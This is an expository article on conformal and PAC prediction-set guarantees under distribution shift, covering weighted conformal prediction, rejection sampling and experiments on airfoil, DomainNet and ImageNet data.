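# Conformal and PAC guarantees under distribution shift

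## Prediction sets and what a change of distribution breaks

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that replaces a predictive model's single answer with a prediction set, such as a short list of labels for a photograph or an interval for a house price. The user chooses an error rate α, often 0.1, and the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any model, even a poor one, and for any size of calibration sample, which is the set of cases used to determine how wide the prediction sets should be. The main condition is that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration sample, and the data that models receive in everyday use often violate it.

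*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces conformal prediction to papers that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators wrote from 1998 onwards, and connects it to the theory of tolerance regions, which dates from the 1940s. Related work covers PAC prediction sets, which have the same form but a stricter guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.

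### From scores to sets

Conformal prediction requires a trained model and a calibration set of m labelled examples not used in training. It also requires a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when the answer y fits the input x badly according to the model. For an image classifier, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses one minus the probability that the model assigns to y. For a model that predicts a number, the usual score is the absolute error, |y − prediction|.

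The most common version of the technique is split conformal prediction, so called because it splits the data between training and calibration. It works as follows:

1. Compute the score of each calibration example, using its true answer.
2. Sort the m scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up to a whole number.
3. For a new input x, put into the prediction set every answer y whose score s(x, y) is at or below the threshold.

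With m = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score. Suppose that score is 0.8. The set for a new photograph then contains every label that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the classifier gives "fox squirrel" 0.55, "marmot" 0.30 and "beaver" 0.10, the set contains "fox squirrel" and "marmot".

The "+ 1" in the formula corrects for the finite sample. With m = 100 and α = 0.1, using the 90th smallest score as the threshold would give coverage of 90/101, slightly under 0.90. The formula uses the 91st, which gives 91/101. The correction also makes k larger than m when there is too little data. At this α, that happens with fewer than nine calibration examples, and the threshold is then infinite, so the set contains every possible answer.

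An older variant, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration, but requires retraining the model for each candidate answer.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that reordering the data does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable but not independent, so exchangeability is the weaker assumption. Because training used separate data, one can treat the score function as fixed, so if the calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable, their scores are too.

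We add the test example's score, computed with its true answer, to the 99 calibration scores. (The true answer is unknown at prediction time, but the proof can refer to it.) We assume for now that no two of the hundred scores are equal. Under exchangeability every ordering of them is equally likely, so the rank of the test score is uniform on 1, 2, …, 100. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the test score does not exceed the 90th smallest calibration score. A test score of rank 90 has 89 calibration scores below it, so it is less than the 90th, whereas a test score of rank 91 has 90 below it and exceeds the 90th. The set therefore contains the true answer for ranks 1 to 90, which have a total probability of 90/100.

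In general the coverage is k/(m + 1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). For m = 99 these bounds are 0.90 and 0.91, and the exact value is 0.90 because 0.9 × 100 is a whole number. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds when there are ties, but the upper bound may not.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the model, though quality does affect the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random collections of labels, large enough to reach 90% coverage but useless.

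### Average coverage and the coverage one actually gets

The 0.90 is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the test example. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Someone who deploys a model has only one calibration set and keeps using the threshold it produced. The coverage of that threshold may be higher or lower than 0.90.

For continuous scores, we can calculate how much the coverage varies between calibration sets. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the scores. A threshold t has coverage F(t), and applying F to the 99 calibration scores gives 99 independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. The threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score, so its coverage is the 90th smallest of these uniform numbers, which has a Beta(90, 10) distribution. This distribution has mean 0.90 and variance α(1 − α)/(m + 2) = 0.09/101, so its standard deviation is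 about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets of this size give coverage below 0.90, and about 6% give coverage below 0.85.

The spread narrows with more data, in proportion to one over the square root of m. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which typically gives coverage between 0.88 and 0.92. That many may not be available. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aircraft design, where engineers want a separate error margin for each region of the aircraft but have only a few costly data points in some regions. The marginal guarantee still holds there, but it gives the engineers little reason to trust the one predictor they have built.

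A PAC guarantee, also called a training-conditional guarantee, addresses this with two parameters, α and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, the resulting set has miscoverage of at most α. A higher threshold achieves this. With m = 99, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which leaves about a 2.5% chance that the true coverage is below 0.90. The 94th would leave about a 6% chance, which exceeds δ. Both figures are binomial tail probabilities, which also underlie the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval. The higher threshold makes the sets larger and raises their average coverage to 0.95.

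Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the stricter guarantee requires the data to be independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeable, because otherwise the quantiles of the calibration scores need not converge to the true quantiles as m grows.

### What "distribution-free" does and does not mean

These guarantees are called distribution-free because they hold for any data distribution, provided that the calibration and test data share it. They do not require normal errors, smooth relationships or a correctly specified model, and they are exact for finite samples.

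The guarantees also do not hold for each input separately. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage overall, so they satisfy a 90% marginal guarantee. A PAC guarantee does not help, because it also concerns the average over test inputs.

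Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs are continuous (no exact value has positive probability) and the answer is a number, any method that achieves 90% coverage at every input for all distributions must return intervals of infinite expected length. This is because a finite sample almost surely contains no example at a given exact input, so the data cannot rule out that the answer there is very different from the answers nearby. Coverage within a few large groups is still achievable by calibrating a separate threshold for each group, provided each has enough examples (at least nine for α = 0.1).

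This limitation becomes serious when the population changes. If group B grows from 10% to 50% of the population, coverage in the example above drops from 90% to 50%, even though neither group has changed. Sets with at least 90% coverage at every input would still average at least 90% under any mixture of inputs.

### Four kinds of change

The source, P, is the distribution of the calibration data, and the target, Q, is the distribution of the data the method is used on. Researchers distinguish several ways P and Q can differ.

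Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of the answer given the input stays the same. For example, a hospital might calibrate a diagnostic model on its own patients and then pass it to a clinic for the elderly. The clinic's patients are older on average, but a patient with a given record is equally likely to have the disease in either place.

Under label shift, the frequencies of the answers change while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. For example, a larger share of a doctor's patients have influenza in winter, but influenza produces the same symptoms as in summer.

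Under gradual drift, the whole distribution changes slowly over time, so the calibration examples differ in distribution from one another as well as from the test example. Electricity use can drift this way as households buy new appliances and change their habits. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) applied standard conformal prediction to Australian electricity-use data and found that coverage stayed far below the 90% target for a substantial period.

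Arbitrary change is the catch-all category, which makes no assumptions about how the distribution moves. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives the example of financial markets after a new law or a major world event. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of stock prices day by day, and intervals with a fixed 90% level failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Their main figure somewhat overstates how common such failures are, because they chose its four stocks from a set of twelve to show the problem clearly.

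All four kinds of change break the proof at the same step, the claim that every rank of the test score is equally likely. Suppose we have the hundred scores but don't know which one belongs to the test example. Under exchangeability, each has a 1 in 100 chance of being the test score. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Conformal Prediction*, that under covariate shift each score's chance is instead proportional to the density ratio w = dQ/dP at its input, which measures how much more common such an input is in the target than in the source.

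Suppose the ten largest scores in the pile belong to difficult inputs with weight 3, and the other ninety have weight 1. The test score is then among the top ten with probability 30/120, or 25%, up from 10%, so coverage for this pile drops from 90% to 75%. If the easy inputs had become more common instead, coverage would have risen and the sets would have been larger than necessary.

Label shift works the same way, except that the weights depend on the label instead of the input. Under gradual drift, the calibration examples no longer share one source distribution that could be used to form a ratio, and an example from last year is less plausible as today's test point than one from last week. Under arbitrary change, the calibration scores may provide no information about the rank of the next score.

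Not every shift breaks coverage, though. Coverage depends on the data only through the scores, so it stays the same when the shift affects only features that the model ignores and that are unrelated to its errors.

### How much shift it takes

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, tested how quickly coverage degrades on nine regression datasets from the public UCI benchmark repository. They randomly split each dataset into three equal parts, trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the first, calibrated 95% intervals on the second using absolute error as the score, and measured coverage on the third. They repeated this 50 times per dataset.

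They created a shift by weighting each test input x in proportion to exp(a · vᵀ(x − x̄)), where x̄ is the average input, v is the direction along which the test inputs vary most, and a sets the strength and direction of the shift. They varied a from −0.64 to 0.64, with a = 0 meaning no shift. This is a pure covariate shift because the weights depend only on the inputs, so the relation between inputs and answers doesn't change.

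Even at small values of a, the intervals often fell short of 95% coverage, sometimes by a wide margin. The paper argues that this matters because the data already vary along v, so a future sample could easily lean either way.

The same a produces different amounts of shift in different datasets, so a small a does not always mean a small shift. If the inputs along v follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt moves their mean by aσ standard deviations. A tilt of 0.02 is negligible when σ is 1 but moves the mean by a full standard deviation when σ is 50. Strong tilts also put most of the weight on a few test points, which makes the measured coverage noisy. The shift is also artificial, and the paper itself describes the exercise as essentially a simulation.

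Even so, the experiment supports the point that the usual check of coverage does not show whether a method will work on new data, and this seems hard to dispute. The check randomly splits one dataset into calibration and test parts, which makes the two exchangeable by construction, so coverage will look good either way. Real shifts can have small causes and still matter. Cauchois and colleagues cite Benjamin Recht and co-authors, who rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell from the published figures by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet.

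The options for handling a shift depend on what is known about it. If the density ratio is known, one can weight the calibration scores to match the target. If one knows only that the target lies within a certain distance of the source, one can raise the threshold to cover the worst case within that distance. If neither is known but the true answer can be observed after each prediction, one can correct the threshold as errors accumulate. These methods rest on different assumptions and lead to different kinds of guarantee, so the first step in any application is to determine which of them can be used.

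## Reweighting calibration data when the shift is known

The hospital that passes its diagnostic model to a clinic for the elderly can correct the calibration without collecting any diagnoses there, if it knows how much more common each kind of patient record is at the clinic. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, called weighted conformal prediction. Each calibration example counts in proportion to its importance weight w(x), the density ratio dQ/dP at its input.

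### Computing the weighted threshold

The split version works as follows:

1. Compute the score and the weight w(xᵢ) of each of the m calibration examples.
2. For a new input x, compute its own weight w(x), and let W be the sum of all m + 1 weights.
3. Give each calibration score the probability w(xᵢ)/W. Give the remaining probability, w(x)/W, to a score of infinity.
4. Take as the threshold the smallest score at which the cumulative probability reaches 1 − α, and form the prediction set as before.

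The point mass at infinity represents the test example, whose unknown score the method treats as the worst possible. If all weights are equal, every probability is 1/(m + 1) and the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction, where the point mass accounts for the "+ 1" in the formula for k. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the probabilities, so the density ratio only needs to be known up to a constant factor. The weighted threshold depends on the new input through w(x), unlike the ordinary threshold, which is the same for every input.

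Suppose nine calibration examples have scores 1 to 9 and the target coverage is 80%. The six lowest scores come from easy inputs, which are half as common in the target as in the source (weight 0.5), and the three highest come from difficult inputs, which are twice as common (weight 2). The weights add up to 9. The table compares the ordinary threshold with the weighted thresholds for two test inputs, with weights 2 and 3.

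| | Total weight | 80% of total | Weight on scores 1–8 | Weight on scores 1–9 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Test weight 2 | 11 | 8.8 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Test weight 3 | 12 | 9.6 | 7 | 9 | infinite |

With a test weight of 2, the threshold rises from 8 to 9 because the high scores now represent more of the target. With a test weight of 3, the nine calibration scores together make up only 75% of the total weight, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer.

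### What an infinite set means

The threshold is infinite whenever the test input's weight exceeds α/(1 − α) times the sum of the calibration weights. In the example, the limit is a quarter of 9, or 2.25. An infinite set means that the calibration set has too few inputs of this kind to support a finite threshold at the chosen α. It doesn't indicate that the input is difficult for the model, because the condition involves neither the scores nor the model. A user who knows the weights can identify these inputs before deployment and fix the problem by collecting more calibration data. With 900 examples in the same proportions, the limit would be 225.

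Infinite sets always contain the truth, so they raise average coverage above that of the finite sets. If 10% of target inputs receive infinite sets and overall coverage is exactly 90%, the finite sets contain the truth only 80/90 of the time, or about 89%.

### Why the weights restore coverage

The ordinary proof relied on exchangeability, under which every example in the pool is equally likely to be the test example. Tibshirani and colleagues replace this with a weaker property. Random variables z₁, …, zₙ are weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

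w₁(z₁) · w₂(z₂) · … · wₙ(zₙ) · g(z₁, …, zₙ),

where reordering its arguments does not change g. Setting every weight function to 1 gives ordinary exchangeability. Under covariate shift, the m calibration examples have weight function 1 and the test example has weight function w.

Suppose we have one calibration example and one test example, a and b, but don't know which is which. If b is the test example, the joint density is p(a) · q(b), which equals p(a) · p(b) · w(b), where w = q/p. If a is the test example, it is p(a) · p(b) · w(a). The common factor p(a) · p(b) cancels, so the odds that the test example is a rather than b are w(a) to w(b). Here w is a ratio for the whole example, input and answer together. It reduces to a ratio for the input alone only under the covariate-shift assumption, which is that the answer has the same distribution given the input in the calibration and test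 data.

With m + 1 examples, the same calculation gives each one a probability of w(xᵢ)/W of being the test example. The test score is a random draw from the pooled scores with these probabilities, so it is at or below their weighted (1 − α) quantile with probability at least 1 − α. The procedure replaces the test example's score with infinity. This doesn't change whether the set contains the truth, because raising a score that is already above the quantile leaves the quantile unchanged. Averaging over all possible pools gives coverage of at least 1 − α in the target, for any score and any m.

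The guarantee is a lower bound on coverage, with no matching upper bound. When there are no ties, ordinary conformal prediction exceeds the target coverage by at most 1/(m + 1). With reweighting, a single example can carry much of the total weight, and coverage can exceed the target by a similar amount. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, showed that the excess again shrinks in proportion to 1/m if the weights are bounded and the scores have no ties.

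The target distribution Q must also be fixed independently of the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. If an engineer uses the calibration results to decide which designs to test next, Q depends on the calibration data and the standard weights no longer apply.

Like the ordinary guarantee, this one is marginal. It might seem that one could get coverage at a particular input by giving more weight to calibration examples near it. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, analysed such weights and found that they can break even the marginal guarantee, with no shift at all. The weighted quantile is valid here because its weights are a density ratio. (For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues use fixed weights that are not density ratios, and accept a weaker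 guarantee.)

### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, each with five input variables, such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, they randomly split the data, using a quarter to fit a linear regression, a quarter for calibration and half for testing. They created the shift by resampling the test set with probabilities proportional to exp(−x₁ + x₅), which favours low values of x₁ (log frequency) and high values of x₅ (a measure of displacement thickness). The target coverage was 90%.

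| Test data | Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weights estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Weights estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

The shift reduced coverage by about 8 percentage points, and weighting restored it. Weights estimated by classifiers trained to distinguish calibration inputs from shifted ones did as well as the true weights on average. Errors in estimated weights can reduce coverage in general, but conditions here were favourable because there were only five variables and logistic regression assumes exactly the kind of tilt that the experimenters had applied. Results with the random forest were less stable, and some of its intervals were much longer.

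The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary-looking shift can substantially reduce coverage and that the correction works at realistic sample sizes. It cannot show whether real shifts satisfy the covariate-shift assumption, because the resampling guaranteed that the assumption held.

Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weighting than it did without shift. Tibshirani and colleagues explain this by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

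effective sample size = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

In the example with nine scores, the sum of the weights is 9 and the sum of their squares is 13.5, so the effective sample size is 81/13.5 = 6. An experiment tested whether the effective sample size explains the spread of the weighted method's coverage. It ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with the calibration set cut down to the effective sample size, and the spread of coverage closely matched that of the weighted method.

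The formula is a rule of thumb, because it ignores where the errors fall. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives the spread for large calibration sets. The variance of the coverage that a given calibration set delivers is approximately

(α² · E_Q[w · 1{covered}] + (1 − α)² · E_Q[w · 1{missed}]) / m,

where the two expectations are averages of the weight over the target, the first counting only examples whose true answer the set contains and the second only those it misses. Misses on high-weight inputs therefore add most to the variance.

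With 900 calibration examples in the proportions used above and α = 0.2, the effective sample size is 600, which gives a predicted standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The new formula gives the same value if misses are equally frequent on easy and difficult inputs, 1.8 points if all the misses fall on difficult inputs, and 1.2 points if they all fall on easy ones. Models often do worst on inputs that were rare in their data, so the rule of thumb will probably underestimate the standard deviation more often than it overestimates it.

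### Weights known by design

Most applications require estimating the density ratio, but randomised trials are an exception. Lei and Candès used weighted conformal prediction for counterfactual outcomes, such as how a patient would have fared with a treatment they did not receive.

The outcome under treatment is observed only for treated patients, so they form the calibration set, while the target is the whole study population. Treated patients may differ from that population in age or health, because these may affect the chance of treatment. Let the propensity score e(x) be the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the population's density to the treated group's is proportional to 1/e(x). If half of the younger patients and a quarter of the older ones receive the treatment, the weights are 2 and 4. For the outcome without treatment,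 the calibration set is the untreated group and the weights are 1/(1 − e(x)).

The designers of a trial choose e(x), so if everyone follows the assigned treatment, the weights are exact and so is the finite-sample guarantee. If every patient has the same chance of treatment, no weighting is necessary. If some kind of patient can never receive the treatment, e(x) is zero and the interval for those patients is infinite, as it should be, because the trial has no evidence of how they respond to it.

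An interval for a trial participant's missing outcome also gives an interval for the treatment's effect on that participant, because the effect is the difference between the missing outcome and the observed one. Lei and Candès tested this in simulations with 1,000 subjects, treatment probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5, and a 95% coverage target. Coverage was almost exactly 95% in all eight settings, even with estimated propensity scores. Bayesian additive regression trees, a popular alternative, had coverage below 95% when the noise varied between subjects.

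Without randomisation, the method requires that no unrecorded factor affects both who receives treatment and their outcomes. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look frail, and frailty is not in the records, then treated and untreated patients with the same x have different prospects, and no weight computed from x can correct for the difference.

### Which score gives the smallest sets

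The coverage guarantee holds for any score, so one can choose the score to make the sets small. Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, proved that when the weights are known, the score 1/f(y | x), combined with a randomised version of the weighted threshold, gives the smallest expected set size in the target among all methods that are valid for every weighted exchangeable distribution with those weights. Here f is the true conditional density of the answer given the input. The result holds for every calibration size.

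The proof considers a pool of m + 1 examples and lets eᵢ be the probability that a rule's prediction set would contain example i's true answer if i were the test example. Validity requires the weighted average of the eᵢ to be at least 1 − α. Li shows that the expected size of the sets is proportional to the expected sum of wᵢeᵢ/f(yᵢ | xᵢ). Covering example i therefore contributes wᵢ to coverage and wᵢ/f(yᵢ | xᵢ) to size, or 1/f(yᵢ | xᵢ) of size per unit of coverage. The smallest sets come from covering the examples with the lowest 1/f first until the required coverage is reached, which is what a threshold on 1/f does. The weight cancels from the ratio of size to coverage, so the best score is the same as without any shift, a case that Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) had already settled in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*.

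Randomisation is needed because covering the last example in full may exceed the target coverage. It makes coverage exactly 1 − α and infinite sets less frequent. For the test input with weight 3 in the earlier example, the randomised rule returns every possible answer only one time in five. However, two users with the same data and input can get different sets.

In practice f is unknown. Using an estimate fitted on separate data preserves the coverage but not the optimal size. In Li's simulations with two well-separated clusters of likely answers, sets built with the estimate had an average length of 0.575, compared with 0.572 for the true density and 0.792 for a competing score designed for short intervals. On each of four public regression datasets with an artificial shift, however, a different score based on the same kind of density estimates gave shorter sets, including 16% shorter on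 a dataset about yachts. The theorem provides a benchmark for known densities but doesn't show which score to use with estimated ones.

### When a hidden cause changes

All of this depends on the covariate-shift assumption, which can fail even when the disease behaves identically at two hospitals. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) considers two hospitals whose patients come from the same subgroups in different proportions. If the subgroup is unrecorded and affects both the recorded features and the outcome, neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds.

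Suppose, for example, that an unrecorded condition affects 20% of patients at the source hospital and 50% at the target. The only recorded feature is a blood test, which is abnormal in 80% of patients with the condition and 20% of the others. Abnormal tests then rise from 32% of patients to 50%, and the share of patients with an abnormal test who have the condition rises from 50% to 80%. The first change alone would be consistent with covariate shift, but the second is not, because covariate shift requires that share to be the same at both hospitals.

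Suppose also that the prediction sets miss only patients with the condition, at a rate that does not depend on the test result. These patients are 20% of the source, so with α = 0.1 and a large calibration set, the unweighted threshold misses half of them. At the target hospital they are 50% of patients, so coverage drops to 75%. Weighting by the blood test raises their share of the total calibration weight from 20% to only about 28%. The threshold then misses about 36% of them and coverage is 82%, so weighting recovers less than half of the loss.

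Only diagnoses from the target hospital could show that the prediction sets miss the true diagnosis too often. Comparing inputs would not reveal the problem, because the weights are the true density ratio for the recorded feature, and after weighting, exactly half of the calibration patients have abnormal tests, as at the target hospital.

Whether covariate shift is a plausible assumption depends on the causal structure of the data. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, distinguish the possible arrangements. If the cause of the shift affects the answer only through the recorded inputs, covariate shift holds and the cause need not be observed. If it acts on the answer, which in turn produces the inputs, the result is label shift, which requires weights on the labels. If it affects both directly, the distribution of the answer given the input can also change.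 Reddy and colleagues found signs that this third arrangement is common in standard tabular benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt covariate shift as a default assumption, especially for data about people, which usually omit important variables.

The remedy, where possible, is to record the variable that explains the shift. In the example, weights of 2.5 for patients with the condition and 0.625 for the others would restore 90% coverage. These weights are easy to obtain because they require only the proportion of each group in the two populations. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies this special case and proves much tighter limits than earlier work on the coverage lost by estimating the weights. But the target hospital must also record the condition, because the weighted threshold includes the test patient's own weight. *Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information*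 (2024) makes explicit that the method needs the variable that explains the shift for every new case as well as for the calibration data.

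## High-confidence guarantees from importance weights

Even with the correct weights, weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets, so a clinic that calibrates once could have coverage below the target for as long as it keeps the threshold. A PAC guarantee limits the probability of such a shortfall to δ. The two main ways to obtain one from importance weights are to discard calibration examples at random so that the remainder follows the target distribution, or to keep all the examples and use a higher weighted quantile.

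### Counting errors on the calibration set

A threshold's misses are the calibration examples whose true answer has a score above it. Without shift, the number of misses for a fixed threshold follows a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability θ, where m is the number of calibration examples and θ is the threshold's true miscoverage. Let F(k; m, θ) be the probability of k or fewer misses. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound after k misses is the smallest θ for which F(k; m, θ) ≤ δ. For a threshold fixed in advance, the true miscoverage exceeds this bound with probability at most δ.

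A PAC prediction set uses the lowest threshold whose Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the miss rate is at most α. If the true miss rate is θ, the probability of no misses in m trials is (1 − θ)^m. For α = δ = 0.05, a threshold with no misses therefore qualifies when 0.95^m is at most 0.05, which requires 59 examples (0.95^58 ≈ 0.051 and 0.95^59 ≈ 0.049). The threshold is then the largest of the 59 scores, and with fewer examples it is infinite. With 93 examples the rule allows one miss, so the threshold is the second-largest score, and with 124 it allows two.

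The bound applies to a threshold fixed in advance, but this rule chooses the threshold using the data. The guarantee still holds because raising a threshold never adds misses. Let q be the score at which the true miscoverage is exactly α, and let k be the largest number of misses that the rule allows. If the chosen threshold's true miscoverage exceeds α, the threshold lies below q, so q also has at most k misses. Since q does not depend on the calibration data, the probability that it has at most k misses is at most F(k; m, α), which is at most δ.

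*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) traces this construction to Samuel Wilks's 1941 work on tolerance regions and extends it to covariate shift.

### Keeping a random part of the calibration set

The crudest extension uses only B, the upper bound on the weights. No event is more than B times as likely in the target as in the source, so a threshold with source miscoverage of at most α/B has target miscoverage of at most α. For α = 0.05 and B = 21, source miscoverage must be at most about 0.24%. The resulting sets are usually much larger than necessary, because the bound is tight only when every miss has the maximum weight.

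Park and colleagues instead use rejection sampling, a technique that John von Neumann described in 1951 for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another:

1. Keep each calibration example with probability w(x)/B, and discard it otherwise.
2. Count the examples that remain, and call this number N.
3. Apply the Clopper–Pearson construction to these N examples, without weights.

An input x occurs in the source with density p(x) and is kept with probability w(x)/B, so the density of the kept inputs is proportional to p(x)w(x) = q(x), the target density. Each input stays paired with its answer, and under covariate shift the distribution of answers given inputs is the same in the source and the target. The kept examples are therefore independent draws from the target, and the binomial argument applies for every value of N. The failure probability δ covers both the random choice of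 which examples to keep and the draw of the calibration data.

In the example from the previous section, 600 easy examples had weight 0.5 and 300 difficult ones had weight 2, so B is 2. Rejection sampling keeps all the difficult examples and about a quarter of the easy ones, which leaves about 450 examples in total. The weighted data had an effective sample size of 600, so discarding examples loses some of the information that weighting would use.

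Because the weights average 1 over the source, the expected number of survivors is m/B. With B = 21, it takes about 59 × 21 ≈ 1,240 calibration examples to get the minimum of 59 survivors on average. Even with that many examples, fewer than 59 survive nearly half the time, and in those cases the prediction set contains every possible answer. A 95% chance of a finite threshold requires about 1,500 examples.

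### When only intervals for the weights are known

If we know only a lower and an upper limit for each weight, a safe threshold must satisfy the Clopper–Pearson condition for every combination of weights within these limits.

The worst case gives every missed example the upper limit of its weight interval and every covered example the lower limit, because an extra miss among the survivors raises the Clopper–Pearson bound and an extra covered example lowers it. Which examples count as missed depends on the threshold, so the algorithm repeats the assignment for each candidate threshold. If the intervals all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ_w and the binomial bound fails with probability at most δ_C, the total failure probability is at most δ_w + δ_C.

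This protection can make the sets considerably larger. If every interval extends 20% either side of the true weight, a threshold with 4% miscoverage appears to have

(0.04 × 1.2) / (0.04 × 1.2 + 0.96 × 0.8) ≈ 5.9%.

Certifying 5% miscoverage requires a true miscoverage of about 3.4%, however large the calibration set is. The worst case is also somewhat unrealistic, because the weights must average 1 over the source distribution and many extreme combinations don't. Park and colleagues considered adding that constraint, but it makes the exact worst case hard to compute.

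Park and colleagues obtained their intervals for the importance weights by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, then sorting the inputs into ten bins by the classifier's output. They computed Clopper–Pearson limits on each bin's share of the source and of the target, and used these to bound the weights. The guarantee also requires that the source and target densities vary little within each bin. They set the allowance for this variation by hand, at 0.001, because estimating it in a 2,048-dimensional feature space was intractable. The finite-sample guarantee in their experiments therefore depends on an assumption that they did not verify.

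### Results on DomainNet and ImageNet

DomainNet contains images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as sketches and infographics. Park and colleagues calibrated on all six styles together and tested on each style separately. They also calibrated on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, and tested on versions with synthetic corruptions and on versions with small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They used a ResNet-101 classifier, adapted to each target with unlabelled images. They set α = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and used 50,000 calibration examples for DomainNet and 20,000 for ImageNet.

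The table gives the miscoverage, with the average number of labels per set in brackets, over 100 random trials. The last two columns both use rejection sampling, the first with a single estimate of each weight and the second with an interval for each weight.

| Target | Unweighted PAC | Weighted conformal | Source level α/B | Single weights | Interval weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw | 0.069 (6) | 0.097 (4) | 0.021 (24) | 0.088 (4) | 0.067 (6) |
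| Real | 0.079 (9) | 0.087 (7) | 0.032 (48) | 0.080 (9) | 0.068 (12) |
| Clipart | 0.105 (10) | 0.101 (11) | 0.000 (345) | 0.080 (19) | 0.060 (26) |
| Sketch | 0.142 (13) | 0.116 (19) | 0.020 (142) | 0.097 (28) | 0.078 (40) |
| Painting | 0.159 (15) | 0.113 (30) | 0.025 (125) | 0.096 (38) | 0.076 (53) |
| Infograph | 0.363 (36) | 0.114 (165) | 0.000 (345) | 0.085 (203) | 0.078 (216) |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 0.090 (6) | 0.096 (5) | 0.000 (1,000) | 0.000 (1,000) | 0.049 (14) |
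| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.127 (9) | 0.111 (67) | 0.000 (1,000) | 0.000 (1,000) | 0.061 (36) |

The interval method's benefit and drawback are clearest on infographics. Unweighted sets missed the true label 36% of the time, and the interval method reduced this to 7.8%. But its sets contained 216 of the 345 labels on average, so they ruled out little more than a third. No choice of threshold can make up for the underlying classifier's error rate, which was 71% on infographics, compared with 37% on sketches.

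On DomainNet, using one estimate for each weight worked slightly better than using intervals, giving smaller sets while keeping miscoverage below 0.1. On ImageNet, the single estimates produced sets containing all 1,000 labels. Park and colleagues suspect that poor weight estimates were the cause. Even one overestimated weight can be very harmful in rejection sampling, because it raises B and makes each of the other examples less likely to be kept.

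Park and colleagues hold weighted conformal prediction to a PAC standard, but Tibshirani and colleagues claimed only marginal coverage for it, and only with the true weights. Even with those weights, about half of all calibration sets would give miscoverage above α. That variation does not explain the average miscoverage of 0.114 on infographics, because the marginal guarantee applies to the average over calibration sets. The most likely cause is error in the estimated weights. The interval method has an advantage here because it allows for such error.

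The trials are too few to confirm a failure probability as small as 10⁻⁵. If a method never fails in 100 independent trials, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure probability is still about 3%. The 10⁻⁵ figure therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions.

### Raising the level of the weighted quantile

Rejection sampling discards most of the calibration set when B is large, which raises the question of whether the ordinary weighted quantile could have a PAC guarantee of its own. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its miscoverage is at most

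α + (√(2B · log(4/δ)) + 2C) · √(B/m).

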